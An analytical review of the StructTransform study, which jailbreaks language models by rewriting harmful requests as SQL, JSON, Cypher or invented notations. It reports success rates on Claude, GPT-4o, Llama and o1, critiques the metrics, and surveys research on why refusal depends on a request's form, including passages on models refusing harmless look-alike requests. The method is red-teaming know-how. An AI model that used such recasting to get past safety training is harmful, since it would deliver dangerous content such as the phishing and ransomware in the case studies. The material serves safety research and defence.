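# StructTransform: jailbreaks that recast harmful requests as SQL, JSON and graph queries

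## How a request is recast in a structured format

StructTransform is a method of getting language models to answer harmful requests that they refuse in plain English. The attacker rewrites the request in a formal syntax, such as a database query or a data schema, without changing what it asks for. In *StructTransform*, Yoosuf, Ali and colleagues (2025) reported that database queries alone drew harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they regarded as strict, for close to 90% of the requests they tried.

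Shehel Yoosuf, Temoor Ali, Ahmed Lekssays, Mashael AlSabah and Issa Khalil carried out the work on StructTransform at the Qatar Computing Research Institute. They posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in February 2025 and revised it in July. The final version appeared in September at ESORICS, a European conference on computer security. In the preprint's abstract, they wrote that the results "show" that safety measures mostly rely on patterns in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads, and do not recognize harmful concepts. In the conference abstract, they softened "show" to "strongly suggests".

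### Safety training and where it stops

A language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large and varied collection of writing. Developers then train it further on much less data. This later stage includes safety training, which teaches the model, among other things, to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a request that its developers trained it to refuse.

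Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, defined this more exactly. The attacker starts from a prompt P that the model should refuse, and submits a modified prompt P′ in the hope of getting an on-topic answer to P. Their running example was a mild question about which tools someone would need to cut down a stop sign. They sorted the replies into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases, such as a reply about another subject, but did not grade the answers for accuracy.

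*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* (2023) proposes two reasons why jailbreaks work. The first is competing objectives, where a prompt puts the model's training to follow instructions in conflict with its training to be safe, as when a user orders it to stay in character as a rule-breaker. StructTransform relies mainly on the second, mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand a harmful request in a form it never learned to refuse. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes the same gap as overfitting, because safety training uses relatively little data and the model learns the patterns in that data too narrowly.

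The clearest case in 2023 was Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as a string of letters and digits. When Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 32 harmful prompts, it answered 3% of them when asked directly and 34% under a Base64 attack. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3% under the same attack, but 91% of its replies were unclear because it mostly could not read the encoding. Mismatched generalization therefore occurs only when the model understands the input and its safety training has missed it. A model that cannot understand the input looks safe, but that protection will disappear as the model improves.

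### The same request in three notations

SQL is the usual language for querying databases that store information in tables. A query names the columns wanted, the table to take them from and any conditions the rows must meet. JSON is a text format for storing and exchanging data as nested pairs of names and values, and a JSON schema describes the fields that a piece of JSON data should have. Cypher is a query language for graph databases, which store items and the relationships between them. A Cypher query describes a pattern of items and relationships in text, with brackets for the items and arrows for the relationships. The graph queries here are therefore text, whereas the attack in *StructBreak* (2026) uses drawn graphs, which the model receives as images.

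Take a harmless request: "List three ways to bake bread at home." As an SQL query it might read:

```
SELECT name, steps
FROM bread_baking_methods
WHERE place = 'home'
LIMIT 3;
```

And as a small JSON schema:

```
{
  "title": "Ways to bake bread at home",
  "type": "array",
  "maxItems": 3,
  "items": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "name": { "type": "string" },
      "steps": { "type": "string" }
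    }
  }
}
```

When a language model is given the query and asked for its results, it uses what it learned in training to generate the rows, which contain the baking instructions. It can do this even if there is no table called bread_baking_methods, in which case a real database would return an error.

The structured versions change the request's grammar. In English, "bake" is a verb with "bread" as its object, but in the SQL version both words are part of a table's name and the only verb is SELECT. The schema splits the request across a title, a limit and a list of fields. The task also looks different, because the model now seems to be returning records or filling in a form. A reader would still take away the same information, and most of the telling words remain, including "bread" and "home", which appear in all three versions.

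The query and the schema only approximately match the meaning of the English request. Three names (sourdough, soda bread, focaccia) would satisfy the English sentence, but the query and the schema both require steps. Yoosuf and colleagues assume that data fitting the schema will carry the same content as an answer to the original request. They test this by checking whether the reply is relevant to the original English request.

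### What the notation covers

The paper's notation is light. A harmful request in plain English is a prompt *p*. A transformation φ turns it into a rewritten prompt *p′*, which the authors also write as *p* ⊕ φ. The model under attack, M_target, gives a response *r* that belongs to one of two sets with no overlap, the harmful responses R_h and the benign responses R_b. The attacker looks for a φ such that

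M_target(*p* ⊕ φ) ∈ R_h.

In the bread example *p* is the English sentence, φ is "write this as an SQL query" and *p′* is the query. (Bread has no harmful answers, so there the formula has nothing to find.)

The formula does not require *p′* to mean the same as *p*. That condition appears only in the surrounding text, where an attack counts as successful only if the response fully satisfies the original prompt. R_b also combines refusals with replies from a model that misread the query. Wei and colleagues separated the two with their "unclear" label. To distinguish them, Yoosuf and colleagues measure refusals separately, and their results are hard to interpret without that measure.

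### Content and structure

Yoosuf and colleagues divide transformations into two kinds. A content transformation, such as rephrasing, role-play, translation or character encoding, changes how a request looks but, in their view, leaves it in natural language. A structure transformation moves the request into a different syntax, such as a data format, a query language or a formula in logic. The division is important because they argue that safety training handles content transformations reasonably well, even unfamiliar ones, but handles structure transformations poorly.

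The formal definitions in StructTransform differ only in the label on φ, so the distinction between them depends on the verbal descriptions. These descriptions are loose, and they pair "semantics" with meaning in one passage and with grammar in another.

Character encoding is hard to classify if the test is distance from ordinary language. Encoding the bread request in Base64 leaves no readable words or visible grammar, while the JSON schema above still has "Ways to bake bread at home" as its title. The encoded sentence is further from ordinary language than the schema, yet the encoding counts as content and the schema as structure. Wei and colleagues called Base64 instructions unnatural and thought it plausible that they lay far outside anything in safety training.

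A better defence of the division is that decoding a Base64 string gives back the original English sentence word for word, whereas an SQL query can't be decoded into a sentence. *CodeAttack* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2024) suggests that encoded text, though it looks foreign to a person, may be closer to ordinary text for a model because it conveys much the same meaning as the original. If that is right, prompts can be sorted by whether they encode an English sentence, which separates Base64 from SQL as Yoosuf and colleagues want. This test works less well for a schema with the whole request in its title, and for CodeAttack's own programs, which contain the words of the original request.

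Other papers classify jailbreaks differently. *StructuralSleight* (Li, Xing and colleagues, 2024) separates disguises of characters, context and structure, which at least puts encoding and role-play in different categories. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) starts from the domains of language that a model's training covered, which seems closer to the idea of mismatched generalization. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues, 2025) uses "structural" more broadly, to study safety that fails to carry over between inputs with the same meaning, including conversations of several turns and sets of images. It is therefore safest to treat "content" and "structure" as names for two groups of experiments in the StructTransform paper, not as measures of how unfamiliar a prompt is to a model.

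### Who does the rewriting

A second language model, M_attack, rewrites the prompts. Yoosuf and colleagues used DeepSeek V3 and gave it instructions and a few worked examples for each format. They chose it partly for its price and partly because it would convert harmful requests, which GPT-4o and Claude refused to do. Using a model for this step makes the method easy to repeat but adds a source of error. If the rewriting garbles the request, the target's reply may count as benign even though the target did not refuse.

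StructTransform treats the target model as a black box. The attacker can send text through the normal chat window or programming interface, read the replies and try again, but cannot see the model's internal parameters, edit the message history or change the system prompt (the provider's standing instructions).

A request can be recast in an existing format or in one that a model invents. The researchers chose SQL and JSON themselves and added the top four of 15 candidates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed and ranked. These were Cypher and three formats for structuring data (YAML, XML Schema and Protocol Buffers). For the invented formats, GPT-4o produced a notation called Symlogix and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced one called Sylph. Since a target model has never seen such a notation, the prompt has to include its definition, and the model works out how to use it from there, an ability called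 in-context learning. This slightly extends the 2023 account of mismatched generalization, because the skill that safety training fails to cover is the general ability to learn a format from a description rather than familiarity with a particular format.

StructTransform uses the term "direct attack" for an attack that uses only a structure transformation. A combined attack adds content transformations, which in the paper are character encoding and role-play.

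### Earlier attempts with code and data formats

Yoosuf and colleagues overstate the novelty of their work when they present it as "a new and previously unexplored dimension of misalignment in LLMs". In 2023, Wei and colleagues had already listed JSON among the unusual output formats that safety training might not cover, and two of their 30 attacks involved it. Those two succeeded on 53% and 34% of the curated prompts with GPT-4, and on 0% and 9% with Claude v1.3.

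In March 2024, Ren and colleagues introduced CodeAttack, which presents requests as unfinished programs for the model to complete. They tested three ways of storing the request in the code, and the average success rate across eight models rose from 51% with the version most like prose to 78% with the version least like it. The trend did not hold for every model. On Llama-2-7b, success fell from 88% with the middle version to 54% with the one least like prose, because the model could not reliably identify the task, much as GPT-3.5 Turbo could not with Base64.

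Ordinary users had also put requests into data formats, though nobody had told them to jailbreak the chatbots. For *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and two other institutions searched logs of real chatbot conversations for the tricks people use. They read about 200 prompts by hand and listed 35 tactics, two of which wrapped a request in JSON or in CSV, a plain-text format for tables. Yoosuf and colleagues acknowledge this finding and say the earlier team did not pursue it. The notation in *StructTransform* also closely resembles that in *WildTeaming at Scale*, including the names M_target and M_attack.

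In that catalogue's JSON examples, however, the user asks in English for a JSON file, so JSON is the form of the reply, whereas in StructTransform the schema is itself the request. Li and colleagues had come closer to this in June 2024 by placing requests inside JSON, XML and text versions of trees and graphs, and the StructTransform preprint does not cite them. A separate team, Zou, Xiao and colleagues, published similar work on query languages, *QueryAttack*, in the same year as StructTransform (2025). Yoosuf and colleagues can fairly claim range, since they put query languages, data formats and invented notations through one procedure, alone and in combination, and built a set of test prompts from the results.

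Before publication, the researchers sent detailed reports to model providers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and emphasized the risk of automated malicious campaigns.

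## What the tests found on Claude, GPT-4o, Llama and o1

Yoosuf and colleagues tested StructTransform on five models from 2024: the October version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the August version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.2 (3 billion and 90 billion parameters) and OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers. They used the 159 requests in the standard test set of HarmBench, a public benchmark. The requests cover subjects such as cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, misinformation and harassment, and HarmBench's creators tried to leave out any that could have an innocent purpose.

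For each request and format, DeepSeek V3 produced up to ten rewritten versions. The researchers set the target models' temperature, which controls the randomness of replies, to 0, so the attempts differed mainly because DeepSeek wrote the query differently each time. They accessed the larger models through OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts to whichever company hosts the model. OpenRouter, the host and the developer can each apply safety filters, and OpenRouter does not disclose which ones are active, so the figures for Claude reflect the model combined with an unknown set of filters.

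### Counting successes and refusals

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of the 159 requests for which at least one attempt produced a harmful, relevant answer. HarmBench's judge model, a fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, checked whether each reply contained harmful content and addressed the original request, but not whether the content would work in practice.

Allowing ten attempts raises the ASR a good deal. If every attempt on a request has the same independent chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

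1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*,

a formula that Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, use to show why attacks with different numbers of attempts are hard to compare. An attack that works 20% of the time would reach 89% over ten attempts, about what SQL achieved on Claude. Real requests vary in difficulty, so this does not mean that SQL worked 20% of the time.

A second measure, efficiency, is the average number of attempts needed, counting only requests where the attack eventually succeeded. For SQL on Claude it was 2.8. Because each request got a maximum of ten attempts, at most 80% of those successes could have come on the first try, so one SQL prompt per request would have succeeded no more than about 71% of the time. Efficiency can also make a weak attack look better than it is, because it ignores failures. YAML needed an average of only 1.6 attempts on Claude,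 but that average covers 20 requests, and YAML never worked on the other 139.

The refusal rate is the share of all prompts that the model explicitly declined, as classified by WildGuard, a small open model trained for content moderation. It and ASR do not have to add up to 100%, because ASR is calculated over requests rather than prompts.

Two people checked the judge by reading 100 randomly selected outputs. They counted 63 and 56 successes, while the judge had counted 62. The individual verdicts differed more than the totals. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.637 between the judge and the first reviewer and 0.588 between the judge and the second. These values imply that the judge disagreed with the first reviewer on 17 outputs and with the second on 20. The second reviewer rejected 13 of the judge's successes and accepted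 seven outputs that the judge had rejected.

That is decent agreement for single replies, but it is less reassuring when one success in ten attempts is enough, because each extra attempt gives the judge another chance to wrongly count a harmless reply as a success. Yoosuf and colleagues also gave no breakdown by model or format, so it is unclear whether the judge was as accurate on database records as on ordinary prose. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges validated on one model's outputs become less reliable on another's, and that the effect of a new attack depends on which model it targets. *LatentBreak* (2025) found that the judge made fewer false positives than a GPT-4 judge and that its scores on the same 159 requests barely changed across three random seeds, although stable scores can still be wrong in the same direction each time.

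### JSON and SQL on their own

The table gives the ASR for each direct attack, with the refusal rate in brackets.

| Model | Plain English | JSON | SQL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.6% (99.4%) | 17.0% (81.0%) | 88.7% (7.9%) |
| GPT-4o | 7.55% (88.7%) | 62.3% (39.6%) | 96.2% (1.2%) |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 7.5% (92.5%) | 78.6% (19.4%) | 76.7% (6.5%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.6% (79.2%) | 83.7% (13.1%) | 86.8% (0%) |

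Of the 159 harmful requests tested on Claude, 1 succeeded in plain English, 27 as JSON and 141 as SQL. The order was the same on GPT-4o, but the gaps were smaller. On the larger Llama model, JSON and SQL had nearly equal success rates, partly because the model sometimes answered SQL prompts with only a string of dashes.

The plain-English column comes from one attempt per request and the other columns from up to ten, which exaggerates the difference. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) showed how large this effect can be. An earlier study had reported a 31% success rate for plain requests to Llama 2 7B, using one reply each. Chouldechova's team sampled 50 replies to each of the same requests at a high temperature, and at least one reply succeeded for 83% of them. Repeating a plain request would have made little difference in the StructTransform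 tests, because the targets ran at temperature 0. Ten English rewordings of each request by DeepSeek would have been a fairer control, but Yoosuf and colleagues did not report such a test.

The paper's comparison with an attack called Jailbroken partly makes up for this. Jailbroken tries 29 disguises from the 2023 work of Wei and colleagues, and a request counts as a success if any of them works. It succeeded on 34.0% of requests on Claude and 59.7% on GPT-4o. SQL did much better on both models with about a third as many attempts allowed. However, Jailbroken beat JSON on Claude, and it beat both formats on Llama 3.2 90B, where it succeeded on 90.6% of requests.

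Claude's low refusal rate on SQL prompts does not show how often it gave harmful answers. If the researchers stopped at the first success, as the limit of "up to" ten attempts suggests, Claude received about 575 SQL prompts. It refused about 45 of them, and the judge accepted 141 replies as harmful. Roughly 390 replies were neither refusals nor harmful answers. Some probably came from garbled queries. In others, Claude may have filled the table with harmless records, a safe response that WildGuard would not count as a refusal. A lenient judge would inflate the ASR most on replies like these.

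### Other formats and combined attacks

Yoosuf and colleagues tested the remaining existing formats only on Claude to save money. They tested the two invented notations on Claude and Llama 3.2 90B. The combined attacks add character encoding and role-play to the structured version of the request.

| Format, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Direct ASR | Combined ASR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SQL | 88.7% | 96.9% |
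| Cypher | 82.4% | 96.9% |
| Protocol Buffers | 27.7% | 69.8% |
| Symlogix (invented) | 23.3% | 61.6% |
| JSON | 17.0% | 93.7% |
| XML Schema | 14.5% | 67.3% |
| YAML | 12.6% | 39.0% |
| Sylph (invented) | 9.4% | 48.4% |

When used directly, the two query languages succeeded far more often than the other six formats, none of which reached a 30% success rate. Claude refused most of the prompts in those six formats, from 56.7% for YAML to 83.8% for Sylph.

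Adding the disguises made every format more effective against Claude, JSON most of all, but did not always help on other models. On GPT-4o, the success rate fell from 96.2% to 90.6% for SQL but rose to 94.3% for JSON. On Llama 3.2 90B, it fell from 71.1% to 38.4% for Sylph and from 85.5% to 80.5% for Symlogix, apparently because the model could not interpret the layered prompts.

Llama 3.2 90B is the only model for which StructTransform reports results for encoding and role-play without a structured format. Role-play alone reached 17.5%, encoding alone 5.4% and the two together 36%. JSON alone reached 78.6%, and adding encoding and role-play raised that to 94.3%. On that model, then, JSON had a larger effect than the other two techniques combined. The matching figures for Claude are missing, so it's harder to say how much of its rise from 17.0% to 93.7% came from encoding and role-play themselves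 and how much from combining them with JSON.

Llama refused only 8.6% of the encoded prompts, but it usually decoded the request without answering it. Counting every non-refusal as a success would have made encoding look like a very strong attack. Nguyen and colleagues found this kind of inflation with requests translated into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The attack's success rate was 96.0% when they searched replies for refusal phrases and 2.7% when a language model graded the replies for specific, convincing content. Yoosuf and colleagues largely avoided this problem by counting only relevant, harmful answers as successes.

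StructTransform also reports two case studies. In one, a JSON attack got Llama 3.2 3B to write 1,000 phishing text messages, which lowered a detector's F1 score (a measure of accuracy) from 0.94 to 0.61. In the other, Claude produced a basic ransomware program.

### Eight versions of every request

The researchers built a test set, StructTransform Bench, from their strongest attacks. It contains eight rewritten versions of each of the 159 requests, or 1,272 prompts in all, and each prompt is tried once per model. The attacks succeed less often with only one attempt. Ten attempts raised the success rate of the combined JSON attack on Claude by 13.73%, which implies a rate of 80% or 82% with one attempt, depending on whether the researchers meant percentage points or a relative increase.

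StructTransform also reports an "adaptive" score, which counts a jailbreak as successful if any of a request's eight versions works. "Union" would be a clearer name, because the attacks don't learn from earlier replies. The eight attacks had an average success rate of 57.33% on Claude and 54.71% on Llama 3.2 90B, and the union score was 100% on both.

Yoosuf and colleagues took the high union scores as a sign that the different attacks succeed on "disjoint" sets of requests, meaning that no request falls to more than one attack. This is impossible. Eight sets with no overlap can cover at most 100% of the requests between them, so their average could not exceed 12.5%. On Claude the eight rates sum to

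8 × 57.33% = 458.64%,

which means that the average request fell to between four and five of the eight versions. The successes overlapped heavily.

Nor does the 100% require any special division of labour between the formats. Suppose the eight attacks had worked independently, each with a 57.33% chance on any request. The share of requests with at least one success would be

1 − (1 − 0.5733)^8 ≈ 99.9%.

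At that rate, the expected number of requests that fail in all eight versions is about 0.2 out of 159. If the eight rates differ but have the same average, the expected union score is even higher. The union score shows that, according to the judge, every request in the set succeeded on Claude in at least one of the eight versions, but it gives little evidence about whether different formats exploit different weaknesses. The choice of attacks also favored a high score on Claude, because the researchers picked the eight after seeing how attacks performed on the same 159 requests, with Claude as their main target.

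The benchmark runs also included Llama 3 8B and two experimental defences built on it, circuit breakers and latent adversarial training, whose results are best discussed with the other defences.

### o1

OpenAI trained o1 with deliberative alignment, which teaches the model to recall the relevant parts of a written safety policy while it reasons and apply them to its answer. Because o1 was expensive to run, Yoosuf and colleagues did not test it on the full benchmark. They tried the combined Cypher attack on all 159 requests, then tried each later attack only on the requests that had not yet succeeded.

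| Stage | Requests tried | Newly broken | Cumulative ASR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Combined Cypher | 159 | 74 | 46.5% |
| Combined SQL | 85 | 31 | 66% |
| Combined JSON | 54 | 11 | 72.95% |
| Invented notation | 43 | 8 | 77.9% |

The counts are calculated from the reported percentages. Only the Cypher figure is an ordinary success rate, because the later attacks were tried only on requests that had already resisted at least one other. Their low yields (31 of 85, then 11 of 54) would probably be higher on the full set. The researchers stopped after four attacks because of diminishing returns, leaving 35 requests that none of the attacks had broken.

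o1's 77.9% is hard to compare with Claude's 100% because Claude faced eight versions of each request and o1 at most four, and further attacks could only have raised o1's total. o1 still seems more resistant. The Cypher attack broke 46.5% of requests on o1 in one attempt, compared with 96.9% on Claude in up to ten, but Claude's average of 1.9 attempts implies that many of those successes came on the first try.

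### Claims that do not match the tables

Several statements in the February 2025 preprint disagree with its own tables.

| Claim in the text | Figures in the tables |
| --- | --- |
| Other formats, including invented ones, reach up to 97% on Claude | Cypher reaches 96.9%; the best invented notation reaches 61.6% |
| Nearly 90% success in fewer than two attempts | SQL on Claude: 88.7% in 2.8 attempts |
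| Combined attacks reach at least 95% in under two attempts | True on Claude only for Cypher (96.9% in 1.9) |
| JSON reaches 86.5% on Llama 3.2 3B | 83.7% |
| Direct Symlogix reaches 80.5% on Llama 3.2 90B | 85.5%; the combined version reaches 80.5% |
| Adding disguises at least doubles success on Claude | Cypher rises only from 82.4% to 96.9% |
| JSON needs about ten times fewer attempts than Jailbroken | About seven times fewer on Llama 3.2 90B, five on Claude |

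The two Llama discrepancies look like minor errors. No whole number of requests out of 159 gives 86.5%, so the table's JSON figure is probably correct. The 97% claim matters more because it could easily mislead readers. Claude refused most direct prompts in both invented notations, and even the combined attacks failed on more than a third of requests. But the claim appears next to the framework for inventing notations, so a reader could conclude that an invented notation almost always works against Claude.

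An overview table near the start of the preprint is also misleading. It lists a 100% success rate for StructTransform beside 77% for PAIR, an attack in which one model repeatedly refines prompts for another, and 63% for WildJailbreak, which draws on tactics from real users. The PAIR and WildJailbreak figures match the results on Llama 3.2 3B, the only model for which the researchers reported those attacks. The 100% matches the union scores on much larger models. On Llama 3.2 3B, direct JSON and SQL attacks still beat both PAIR and WildJailbreak, but by a narrower margin than the table suggests.

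The abstract of Yoosuf and colleagues' conference version still reports success rates of nearly 90% on Claude and, for combined attacks, over 96% with no refusals. Both figures are accurate for SQL, but the second does not apply to all combined attacks, since Claude refused 56.7% of the combined YAML prompts.

### A separate test with query languages

*Making Them a Malicious Database*, a February 2025 preprint by Zou, Xiao and colleagues, tested much the same idea with an attack called QueryAttack. It drew on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, and covered 13 models, though not Claude. GPT-4 split each request into three parts, and a program placed these into fixed templates modelled on nine kinds of code, including SQL, Python and web addresses. The prompt also explained the templates to the target model and presented the exchange as educational, so QueryAttack changes more than the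 format of a request.

The researchers removed disclaimers from each reply, and a GPT-4 judge then scored it from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, with only a 5 counting as a success. For each model, they report the success rate of the code style that worked best and an "ensemble" rate for all the styles together.

| Model | Best single style | Ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 82.2% | 93.8% |
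| GPT-4o | 90.6% | 96.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 85.6% | 95.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 95.6% | 99.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.8% | 88.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.8% | 73.6% |

The figures in the single-style column are somewhat inflated, because Zou and colleagues chose the best style after seeing the results. GPT-4o's 96.4% is not directly comparable with the 96.2% that StructTransform's SQL attack reached on the same model, because the requests, judges and numbers of attempts all differ. Still, a second team, with its own prompts and a strict scoring rule, also found GPT-4o highly vulnerable to requests written as queries.

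On Llama 3.1 70B, the SQL and web-address patterns drew more refusals than the other styles and scored lower for harm. The ensemble's attack success rate rose from 88.9% on Llama 3.1 8B to 92.9% on the larger Llama 3.1 70B, but was only 73.6% on Llama 3.3 70B, a newer model of the same size.

StructTransform tested o1 on only 50 requests, also because of cost, and the ensemble succeeded on 50% of them. With a sample this small, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points.

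## Why refusal can depend on the form of a request

Yoosuf and colleagues infer from results like these that refusal depends on token patterns rather than harmful concepts, and they describe it as "akin to pattern matching". This is a claim about what happens inside the models, but StructTransform measured only the models' replies.

The main evidence is that Claude refused nearly every request in English but few of the SQL prompts made from them. If refusal depended only on a request's content, and the SQL version has the same content, the two refusal rates should be close.

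Those numbers fit equally well with a weaker claim, that a model might recognize a harmful request in any format it can read, but its decision to refuse also depends on the wording and layout. Developers would have to teach a general concept of harm to a model that lacks one, but if the model has the concept and fails to act on it, something as simple as translating the prompt into plain English before judging it might help.

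### JSON, SQL and the invented notations

Claude refused JSON prompts about ten times as often as SQL prompts, and GPT-4o showed a similar gap. Yoosuf and colleagues suggest that JSON attacks were already in public collections of jailbreaks, so developers had probably trained against them, and that the resistance did not carry over to SQL. This explanation is a guess, because they had no access to either model's safety data. If it is right, it would be good evidence that the models were pattern matching.

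Another possible explanation is that Claude may have refused the JSON prompts because they still read much like the English ones. A JSON schema can keep the original request almost intact in its title, whereas an SQL query breaks it up. If this explanation is right, refusal would still depend on form, but it wouldn't require Claude to have been trained on JSON.

The results for the invented notations, Sylph and Symlogix, are harder to explain. Neither can have appeared in Claude's safety training, so on a simple reading of mismatched generalization, where models fail to refuse harmful requests in unfamiliar forms, Claude should have refused few of them. Llama 3.2 90B did refuse few, 7.2% of the direct Sylph prompts and 8.7% of the Symlogix ones, but Claude refused 83.8% and 72.0%. When the attack added encoding and role-play, Claude refused only 11.6% of the Sylph prompts and gave harmful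 answers to almost half of the requests, so it could understand at least some of the Sylph material.

So an unfamiliar notation alone does not get a harmful request past Claude. Claude may have recognized the harm despite the notation, or the prompt itself may have looked suspicious. Defining the notation makes the prompt more than 800 tokens long, and ordinary users rarely define a new notation before asking a chatbot a question.

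### Syntax and task change together

Rewriting a harmful request as a query also changes the apparent task from giving advice to returning records. A model might refuse less often because of the syntax, the new task, or both.

Two further tests would help to separate these, one with a plain-English request for a table with the same columns and one with the SQL query but a request for an essay. Yoosuf and colleagues report neither. On Claude, the two formats that worked well on their own were both query languages, so the task of running a query may matter as much as the syntax. The task is probably not the whole explanation, though, since the definitions of the invented notations also contained example queries with responses, and Claude mostly refused those prompts.

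### The same request in eight grammatical forms

*Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) is a cleaner test because it kept requests in English and changed only their grammar. It started with 100 harmful requests, all phrased as commands, from JailbreakBench, a public test set. Llama 3.3 70B rewrote each one as a statement, a conditional, a noun phrase, a passive question, and an active question in the present, past and future tense. With the bread example, the command might be "Explain how to bake bread at home" and the conditional "If someone wanted to bake bread at home, how would they do it?"

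They tested 16 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and sampled ten replies to each prompt. An attack succeeded if WildGuard judged at least one reply both compliant and harmful. The conditional was the most successful form for every model, with an attack success rate between 15 (Tulu 3 70B) and 71 (Apertus 8B) percentage points higher than the command's. This gap grew with model size in three of the eight families, so larger models were not reliably safer.

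The team also tested whether the models still registered the harm. They trained a simple classifier, or probe, on the models' internal activity as the models read commands, then used it to sort harmful from harmless requests in all eight forms. Its accuracy stayed at around 70% across the forms, compared with 50% for guessing. This supports the weaker claim, since the internal signs of harm remained detectable after the changes that weakened refusal. But 70% is not very high, partly because the harmless requests were deliberately written to resemble the harmful ones. Each test set also had only about 60 prompts, so a modest drop in accuracy could have gone unnoticed.

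Klerings and colleagues looked for a cause in a small model, Gemma 2 2B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many features, some of which people can interpret. They searched the early layers for features that would push the model towards refusal and differed between commands and conditionals. The most effective one was automatically labelled "imperative forms of verbs and expressions related to actions or commands".

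In 97 cases, Gemma had complied with a harmful request phrased as something other than a command. When the researchers strengthened the imperative feature, Gemma refused in all 97. Three random features at the same strength caused refusals in 18% of cases on average. The comparison somewhat favours the imperative feature, because the researchers had selected it, and tuned its strength, for its effect on the refusal signal. Features with a similar effect on that signal but no link to grammar would have been a stricter control.

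Strengthening the feature also made Gemma refuse about half to two-thirds of the harmless look-alikes it had been answering. Weakening it on the original commands led to harmless replies in 23% of cases and harmful ones in only 8%. In a separate check, three larger models refused almost no everyday harmless commands. Klerings and colleagues describe the mechanism as a soft AND-gate, in which signs of harm and the form of a command both push the model towards refusal. They go too far in suggesting that syntax is "necessary" for refusal, since Gemma refused 76 of the 100 harmful conditionals without any intervention.

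*Mood Matters* traces the problem to training data. In the later-stage training sets for three open model families, between 59% and 87% of the English prompts ended in a command rather than a question. In two of those families, the safety examples were more evenly split between commands and questions than the rest of the data, which makes the link to training data less direct.

A retraining experiment gives stronger evidence. The team trained three versions of the base Llama 3.1 8B model, which had received no safety training, on a sample of ordinary instruction data. One version got no safety examples, one got safety examples written as commands, and one got them in varied forms. The table shows the share of harmful requests to which each version gave a harmful answer in at least one of ten tries.

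| Form of the request | No safety examples | Commands only | Varied forms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Command | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Statement | 27% | 5% | 7% |
| Conditional | 90% | 85% | 8% |
| Noun phrase | 68% | 56% | 10% |
| Present-tense question | 69% | 38% | 10% |
| Past-tense question | 86% | 58% | 10% |
| Future-tense question | 76% | 40% | 11% |
| Passive question | 76% | 49% | 13% |

Safety examples written as commands eliminated successful attacks in that form but barely reduced those written as conditionals. Varying the examples cut the success rate for conditionals from 85% to 8% and left scores on general ability tests about the same. It also raised the rate for commands from 0% to 23%, perhaps because the varied set contained fewer commands with refusals while the rest of the training data still trained the model to follow commands. The worst-case rate after retraining was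 therefore 23%, not the 8% reported in the paper's introduction.

This is direct evidence that the forms of the requests in the safety data affect which requests a model refuses. However, it concerns English grammar, and Klerings and colleagues did not test SQL or JSON. Their imperative feature might respond differently to a query that begins with SELECT, although that is also a kind of command. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) found a related effect, in which models link sentence patterns to subject areas strongly enough that the pattern sometimes overrides the meaning. Their results on refusal were mixed.

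The effect may also be weaker in the most capable models. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports tests of frontier models on paraphrases, translations, mixtures of languages and indirect framings. Most average effects were small and not statistically significant, and the significant ones were usually shifts toward more caution. The models still treated individual requests inconsistently, including by refusing some harmless ones.

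### Alarming words

Refusal does not always depend on alarming words in the request. In a control experiment on Qwen2.5 1.5B, Kwon (2026), *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, compared 120 harmful requests containing words from a fixed list of alarming terms with 120 from the same collection containing none. The model refused every request in both groups.

Refusal rates in both groups were at the ceiling, so a small effect of the words could not have shown up. Kwon repeated the comparison on SmolLM2, a model that refuses less often, and it refused 66% of prompts with alarming words and 59% of those without them. The words had a larger effect on harmless prompts. Qwen refused 59% of those that sounded dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process, and 8% of ordinary ones. However, these two groups came from different collections and differed in more than vocabulary.

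So a keyword filter describes refusal poorly, at least in these two small models. Kwon's prompts were all ordinary English sentences, though, and Yoosuf and colleagues could reply that a pattern may be far more complex than a list of words. But if "pattern" can mean anything a model has learned about how harmful requests look, the contrast between patterns and concepts becomes hard to test.

There is also some evidence that refusal draws on an internal representation of harm. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) swapped parts of OLMo 3 7B's internal activity between 42 matched pairs of requests to see which parts changed its tendency to refuse. Refusal responded to a narrow harm signal, and not to most of the broader moral information the model used to judge right and wrong. Refusal in Llama 3.1 8B seemed to draw on more of that information. These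 results count against the stronger claim that models refuse without any concept of harm, but they don't show whether the harm signal still appears when the request is an SQL query.

### Refusing harmless requests too

A high refusal rate on harmful prompts can mean that the model recognized the harm, or that it refuses nearly everything in that format. To tell these apart, researchers need to send harmless requests in the same format. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, define the harm gap as

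Δ = *r*_harmful − *r*_harmless,

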